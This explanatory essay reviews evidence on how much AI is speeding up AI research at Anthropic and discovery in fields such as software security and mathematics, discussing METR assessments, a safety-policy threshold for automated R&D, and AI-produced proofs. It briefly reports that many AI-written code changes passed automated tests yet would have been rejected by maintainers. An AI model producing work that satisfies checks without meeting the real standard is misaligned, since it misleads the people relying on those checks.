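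The gains might shrink quickly if broad abilities depended on data that AI could not produce inside a data center. AI could then make rapid progress in software, mathematics and games while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check. An AI system excellent at raising test scores might also lack the judgment to find a fundamentally better way of learning.

Davidson expects this gap to close quickly. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Similarly, an architecture designed for language also works for images, sound and controlling robots. He therefore expects AI to discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then to use it to learn ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn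 from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, though companies might refuse to share their data.

The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but AI may not be able to find the algorithm through experiments on computer tasks, especially if the discovery takes judgment that AI cannot learn from quick feedback. Davidson's forecast for the wider economy depends on AI making that discovery during the explosion.

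### Which bottleneck has the strongest evidence

The best-supported obstacle to a software intelligence explosion is a shortage of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu's results are mixed, but the finding that algorithms have improved more slowly in small models is separate evidence that past software progress depended partly on increases in computing power. Agents' tendency to run out of easy gains is easier to observe but may disappear as they improve, whereas a shortage of chips would remain even if AI could do every research task. The arguments about training time and data rely mostly on simple models and judgment.

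AI companies could do much to settle the question about computing power. Cunningham and colleagues say the best test would be an experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, with random amounts of labor as well as computing power. This would be expensive, though using AI agents in place of human researchers would make it cheaper. Companies could also measure algorithmic progress at several model sizes, which would show how much of that progress might continue if the largest models stopped growing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much each bottleneck slows them and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

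The cheapest way to test whether limited computing power would stall the loop is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that doubling their researchers would achieve little without more computing power, then adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would probably speed up progress less than hoped.

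## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

By late 2026, figures for how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic differed widely. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different stages of the work and some of the gain is lost at each stage. More code helps only if it leads to informative experiments, the experiments help only if they lead to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one of the things that make a model better.

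### METR's developer trials

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers felt faster, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and experts had forecast a cut of 38 to 39 percent, according to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel.

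AI tools have improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is mainly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR later tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but developers had become reluctant to work without AI. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of them held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for two of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other eight. If the developer enters only the eight, the trial will show no effect from AI. The trial was also probably missing the most enthusiastic AI users, so METR considered its new estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup.

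Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking mainly how much more value they created with AI, because a gain in speed can overstate the gain in value (METR, 2026). For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of sixteen. The work is sixteen times faster, but if the chart was never worth sixteen hours, the researcher has not gained fifteen hours' worth of research.

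### More code and more research

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic later reported that the share of work completed under only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

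None of these figures measures progress. Suppose a research project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 22.5 hours, and the researcher finishes about 1.8 times as many projects. If each project used the same amount of code as before, total code would also be only 1.8 times as much. An eightfold rise means that each project now has about four and a half times as much code, and the extra code is probably less valuable than the code people wrote when it took longer to write.

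In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic describes it as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it did not save anyone four years. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

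The true gain could still be large. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than double each Anthropic researcher's productivity. A simple version of such an argument assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by $8^s$, where $s$ is the share of that output that depends on code. Output grows by a factor of 2.8 if $s$ is a half, 2 if it is a third, and 1.5 if it is a fifth.

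The argument therefore holds only if code matters a good deal, extra code keeps being useful, and the new code is as good as the old. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only code that it merged, which is a stricter standard than passing tests. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

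Revenue is an even less direct measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose simply because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

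### What researchers think AI does for them

Asking researchers how much AI helps them should capture more of its effect than counting their code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about working with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median answer was a fourfold gain in output. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which excluded extra work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

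Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the claim in its title would literally mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour without tiring. The post describes such a large gain as very unlikely.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of staff surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of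 other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### Longer tasks and better models

Tests of AI models avoid the problem of self-reports. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. By 2026, Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months, down from every seven. The time horizon was four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about 90 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

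The 12-hour figure is rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide because METR had few tasks that long and had often guessed how long people would take to do them. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks.

Longer time horizons also do not show that AI caused the faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but suggests that reinforcement learning may be responsible. Companies could expand this kind of training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing power. Once it used a large part, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power, and progress would slow again.

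Anthropic's tests are closer to actual research. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

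### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the best evidence so far because it examined how fast a company's models were improving and used the company's internal data. The work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

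METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many tests into one score. Scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

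METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thought other causes had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

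The researchers METR interviewed said AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though they saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### Reasons to doubt the twofold figure

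The public cannot check METR's reasoning in full because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the evidence most needed to assess the software feedback loop. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

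METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Saturated benchmarks make the index harder to interpret. If a model gets 97 percent of a test right, a much better model can gain only three more points, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answers in the key. The index then depends increasingly on a few difficult tests. Those tests mostly have clear answers, so it is also uncertain how much of the improvement extends to messier work.

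The acceleration looks smaller across the industry. When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The twofold figure applies only to Anthropic, so it does not show that AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed.

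Anthropic may instead have made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. A single jump of 14 points on top of the old pace would also produce a gain of 29 points in one year, but the gain would fall back to 15 the next year.

Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have used more computing power than the trend predicts, since it reportedly belonged to a new class of larger models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a jump with no change in pace afterwards, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The commenter dprkay found that a jump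 at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data well, which would still be a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

### Anthropic's own estimate and its warning threshold

Anthropic had already estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company expressed growing uncertainty about the risks. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had saturated.

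The private version of the report was closer to METR's later conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 that autumn, and one of about 1.7 with a new Haiku model.

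The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI crosses it if the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the work, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

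In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks the results show that Anthropic had already passed it.

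Whether Cotra is right depends partly on how strictly one reads the second condition. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised progress to 1.8 times the old pace. That falls short if AI alone has to double the pace, but is enough if AI only has to be the main cause. No estimate is precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2, so the safety policy cannot sensibly depend on the exact figure.

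### Research judgment

METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, but researchers also have to decide which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to make these decisions, using 129 moments from real work when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It rated the model's choice as better 51 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The trend is informative, but these rates overstate how well the models compare with researchers because Anthropic picked moments when it knew the person had gone wrong.

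*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, gave AI harder tests of judgment and added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements. Performance on tasks that a computer can check was still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

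Designing useful tests is part of METR's research, so this failure is direct evidence that AI could not yet replace a researcher there. The failure is compatible with a twofold speedup at Anthropic, where people still choose the direction and AI does much of the work.

Anthropic argues that AI systems' poor judgment may not hold AI research back much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for the next few improvements to a model, but it supports a forecast of full automation less well, because someone still has to notice when the whole approach has stopped working.

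### Faster progress and faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' work by more than that, because progress also depends on training compute, which METR found was not growing faster than before. Cotra works backwards from the twofold figure. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

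Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally to algorithmic progress and can partly replace each other, so progress rises with the square root of labor. To make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast without extra computing power, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. The answer is sensitive to how much labor matters, as this calculation with other exponents shows:

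| Exponent on researchers' labor | Labor speed-up needed for 2x algorithmic progress | Labor speed-up needed for 3x algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4x | 9x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 39x |

Cotra then raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at twice its old pace. A tenfold speed-up would mean each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

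Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to her own estimate. This only weakly supports the estimate, since people have misjudged their own speed before and Cotra's figure could easily have been fourfold or twentyfold. The calculation also assumes that faster labor caused nearly all of the extra progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of it came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which case researchers would not have needed to speed up as much.

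Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. METR's result shows that a modest improvement in models can greatly increase research labor. It also counts against the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck argument, because extra labor has already sped up progress considerably. But algorithmic progress is only two to three times as fast as before, which is below the limit of about six times that Davidson had calculated from estimates for US manufacturing, so a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later.

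## How much AI has sped up discovery in other fields

Anthropic's figures come from one company measuring its own product. Other fields keep public records, such as lists of software flaws and unsolved mathematical problems, and the results of contests to make a program run faster. If AI is speeding up discovery in those fields, the records should show discoveries coming more often than before.

Cunningham and Rush (2026), in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, collected all the series of this kind they could find in August 2026. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought the effects of AI might become visible. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, whoever made it, so they did not have to decide how much credit AI deserved for each one. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably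 remain.

Researchers found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but saw no clear acceleration in algorithm records. By the end of November, their findings on mathematics and on one of the algorithm records were out of date.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a computer system. The table shows how many vulnerabilities became public in four widely used pieces or families of software. OpenSSL encrypts internet traffic, and cURL transfers data between computers.

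| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI or AI security firms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 69% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 1% |

AI clearly explains much of the rise for OpenSSL and cURL. For Firefox and Microsoft, researchers may have used AI without saying so, or companies may have spent more on ordinary security work because they feared attackers would use AI.

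The number of known flaws can rise faster than security improves. Cunningham and Rush found that serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. An exception was cURL, where flaws above the lowest severity rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. They also cite the security company VulnCheck, which counted 45 percent more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have used. That gap may narrow because attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw.

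The rate of discovery may also fall again. Many of these flaws were in old code, and AI made it easier to look for them. Once people have found most of the old flaws that AI can detect, further discoveries will depend on better AI or on mistakes in new code.

### Records for algorithms

Cunningham and Rush studied seven measures of how efficient algorithms are, and none showed a change comparable to the one in vulnerabilities. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 points of playing strength a year since 2013 and was still improving at about that pace. The only change to Stockfish credited to a language model made it 0.6 percent faster. No one had set a new record since October 2023 in the best-known contest for compressing a large piece of Wikipedia.

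AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, but they accounted for a fairly small part of the progress. Records came more regularly after September 2025, possibly because contestants were using AI without crediting it. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23 percent, which was not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

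Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because AI had done well on individual optimization problems. In January 2026, for example, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five problems they tried, with a simple model and very little computing power.

Gains on individual problems can have little effect on the whole process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, made one routine used in training the Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this cut total training time by only 1 percent, which implies that the routine had taken up only about 5 percent of that time.

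### Mathematics up to August

Mathematicians post most new papers on the website arXiv before journals review them. In combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging things, they posted 377 papers in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July they posted 743, nearly twice as many.

Cunningham and Rush also checked lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, because they did not treat the number of papers as a measure of discovery. On one of the more useful lists, Ben Green's 100 open problems, mathematicians solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. In roughly the next eight months, people and AI solved two more and half of another. At the old rate, there would still be about a one in eight chance of that many results, so Cunningham and Rush were right to call the evidence weak.

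The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős showed a clearer rise in the pace of solutions, and AI solved many of the problems in 2026. But the dates are unreliable, and the pace had already picked up in 2024, for reasons Cunningham and Rush could not explain.

The most impressive result so far came in May, when an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old geometry problem about how often the same distance can occur between points. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* described it as the first AI proof that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had produced it without AI.

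### The results of autumn 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Work done mainly by AI then solved two more and half of another in less than three months.

According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), OpenAI announced the first result on September 8. It showed that a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not always stay smooth. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI heavily, proved that the flow can break down even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

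On November 20 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

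The half-solved problem comes from particle physics. OpenAI proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. The other half, whether the lightest particle in the theory must have a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

The jump from one such problem in 26 years to two and a half in three months is not a coincidence. It exaggerates how much mathematics as a whole has sped up, because AI companies choose well-known problems and can spend heavily on them. But AI is also producing many lesser-known results. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once.

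One of the series that Cunningham and Rush had marked as flat also changed that autumn. The matrix multiplication exponent, $\omega$, describes how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ tables takes about $n^{\omega}$ operations. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 the best figure was 2.3713. The six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024.

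On October 2 OpenAI published a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined. Before the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had explained the proof for other researchers, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) had given a more direct proof that shows how to build the algorithm. Many researchers had expected the true answer to be 2, but on November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better than 9/4, with the main result written in a form that a computer can check.

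This series is now a poor measure of acceleration. It shows one huge drop and should stay flat from now on, because OpenAI's November proof rules out any further improvement. The discovery also has almost no practical use so far. Lowering the exponent from 2.3713 to 2.25 would in theory cut the work for tables with 10,000 rows by about two thirds, but the exponent describes only how the work grows for extremely large tables and leaves out the method's fixed overhead. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says the result would not change practical computing.

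### Checking the proofs

AI can now write proofs far faster than mathematicians can read them. A computer can check every step instead if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. About 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

A successful check needs some care to interpret. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, breaks the problem into four questions:

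- Does the statement in the code mean what people think it means?
- Does the code run without errors?
- Does it prove that statement, and not a slightly different one?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a severe test of verification because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code with no paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that volunteers checked the proof within about a day. Dozens of people ran the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs written in different languages accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

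The checking went quickly partly because experts had already agreed how to write the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. Nobody had done this for Yang–Mills theory, so a committee of five physicists and mathematicians had to decide whether OpenAI's definitions described the real theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first formal statement was "a bit too weak" to establish this. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee was already working on the definitions on November 3, when Douglas and colleagues hoped to finish very soon, and it announced the outcome on November 25. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof depends on.

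A written proof can also differ from the code that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written argument. The computer check therefore supports the theorem but does not test the written argument.

AI can help check ordinary proofs too. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that several people had used AI to help find problems in it.

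### Proof and understanding

Mathematicians want proofs partly for ideas they can use on other problems. By that standard, the autumn's results vary greatly. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three of them by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, was ready for people to read. The November proof about Navier–Stokes had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof existed only as code.

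Turning that code into an explanation is slow even with AI. According to Torres, Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide within two days, but the guide relies on thirteen assumptions it does not prove.

Tao (2026), one of the best-known living mathematicians, raised this concern in a series of posts in September, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao argued that an AI solution to a good open problem could make it harder for the field to advance, because working on such a problem leads people to develop new methods. If AI supplies the answer in a form that nobody can learn from, the field gains few methods and has one less problem to motivate new ones.

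With matrix multiplication, by contrast, people simplified OpenAI's argument and extended it within weeks. Even a proof that nobody understands has some use. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption. AI systems may also be able to build on formal proofs directly, which would make progress in mathematics depend less on how fast people can absorb new ideas.

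### More output and more discovery

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked for signs of faster science in about 70,000 arXiv papers and in records of nearly everything posted there over 20 years. By June 2026, the number of papers had grown dramatically only in AI, where it had more than quadrupled in recent years, though a field can publish more without learning more. Across other fields, Brand saw a slight, recent acceleration limited to a few areas.

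Brand also found no increase in results per paper, whether counted as figures, tables or theorems. Researchers who had been posting since before 2020 had their names on more papers each year, but mostly because teams were larger. If three researchers who each write two papers alone add one another's names to all six, each has six papers instead of two, but the total is still six. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person was roughly flat.

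Brand then had AI review 4,800 published proofs. The rate of mistakes that AI can catch seems to have risen in 2025, though it should have fallen if authors had started using AI to check their work. Some of the mistakes were simple slips in algebra. Brand suspects that many researchers were not yet using AI this way.

These results describe AI's effect up to 2025 better than its effect in 2026. The number of combinatorics papers began rising steeply only after January, and Brand's study of errors ended with 2025. The number of papers has doubled since then, but the number of results may not have, because nobody has repeated Brand's count of results per paper or errors per proof for the new papers.

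The data on how output at one stage affects the next are better for software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Brand adds that lines of code rose more than tenfold in the same study. Brand also notes that a release is often not the end of the process, so the effect on useful new features may be smaller than the effect on releases.

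The gap between 180 and 30 percent has two possible explanations. Testing, design and decisions about what to build may be bottlenecks, in which case more code will keep having little effect until those steps speed up too. Or developers may be putting much more work into each release, in which case the number of releases understates the gain. Counting papers in mathematics has the same problem, because a paper that settles a famous conjecture counts the same as one that proves a result of no interest.

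The number of papers or lines of code is therefore weak evidence that research will speed up. Solutions to problems chosen in advance are better evidence, because nobody can increase the count by picking easier questions afterwards. But there are few such problems, and companies can pick the famous ones, so a long list such as Green's, with every problem attempted and every date recorded, would be a fairer measure than the Millennium problems.

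### Why some fields sped up more than others

One explanation is that AI does best where results are easy to check. A computer can test a formal proof, and a working attack shows that a vulnerability is real. This makes it easier to train AI by trial and error, and it lets researchers have AI try thousands of approaches without reading the failures.

Easy checking cannot fully explain the differences between fields, because results in the algorithm contests are also easy to check. A run of the NanoGPT speedrun takes under two minutes, yet AI had made only a modest difference there by August. Cunningham and Rush suggest four other reasons.

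Money is probably the main reason AI has sped up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws, and nobody has spent nearly that much on a chess program. But according to the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, people have used a lot of AI on the NanoGPT speedrun and made little progress.

Extra AI researchers may also be more useful for finding vulnerabilities than for breaking records, because vulnerabilities are mostly independent. Cunningham and Rush do not discuss this difference. If 1,000 AI agents search different parts of a program and 50 of them each find a flaw, all 50 flaws count. But if 50 agents each find a way to speed up the same training program, many of the improvements will overlap or stop working once someone has adopted the others.

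Companies may also be hiding their discoveries. An AI company has good reason to publish a famous theorem but keep a better training method secret, so Anthropic or OpenAI could be making rapid progress on algorithms even though the public record is flat. Companies may even be slowing public progress. Anthropic, for example, limited how much its Claude Fable 5 model would help outsiders build advanced language models.

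The last reason is poor records. If nobody knows exactly when problems were solved, the solutions get spread over the wrong years and a sudden rise looks gradual. The makers of Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling, publish its speed only once a year, so their data could not have shown a change that began in 2026.

Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons matters. Spending the same amount on AI in several fields would at least separate the effect of money from the rest.

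The results also differ in how much human guidance the AI received. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes, whose reporting Torres summarises, wrote that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge guided Claude for months. Cunningham and Rush note that even a result from a generic prompt can rely on human expertise, because people choose the problem, train the model and check the answer. The hardest results may therefore still depend on a small number of experts, which would limit how many such results AI can produce at once.

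### From mathematics to experimental science

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which store almost every recorded fact, had not made a single discovery. AI has since solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades, and at least one of its arguments was new and simple enough for people to improve on within weeks. This is strong evidence for one part of Amodei's argument, that more intelligence can produce major discoveries.

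AI's results in mathematics are much weaker evidence that other sciences will speed up as much. Mathematicians need no equipment and can verify a proof by checking it, whereas a chemist with an excellent theory still has to make the compound and see what it does. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula gives physical inputs a weight of 30 percent across research as a whole, but mathematics is nearly all thinking, which makes it close to a best case for AI.

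This limit also applies to results about the equations of physics. According to Tao, engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations of fluids work, and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how they model weather or climate. The Yang–Mills proof puts a theory that physicists already use on firm foundations but gives them no new measurements.

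The speedup depends mostly on whether a computer can run the test. Finding software vulnerabilities sped up more than anything else in METR's data because an agent can try an attack on a copy of the software and see the result at once. Fields with reliable simulations could benefit similarly. But a simulation is reliable only where experiments have shown that it matches reality, and a new kind of material or drug may behave in ways those experiments did not cover.

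## Experiments, trials and other steps that thinking does not shorten

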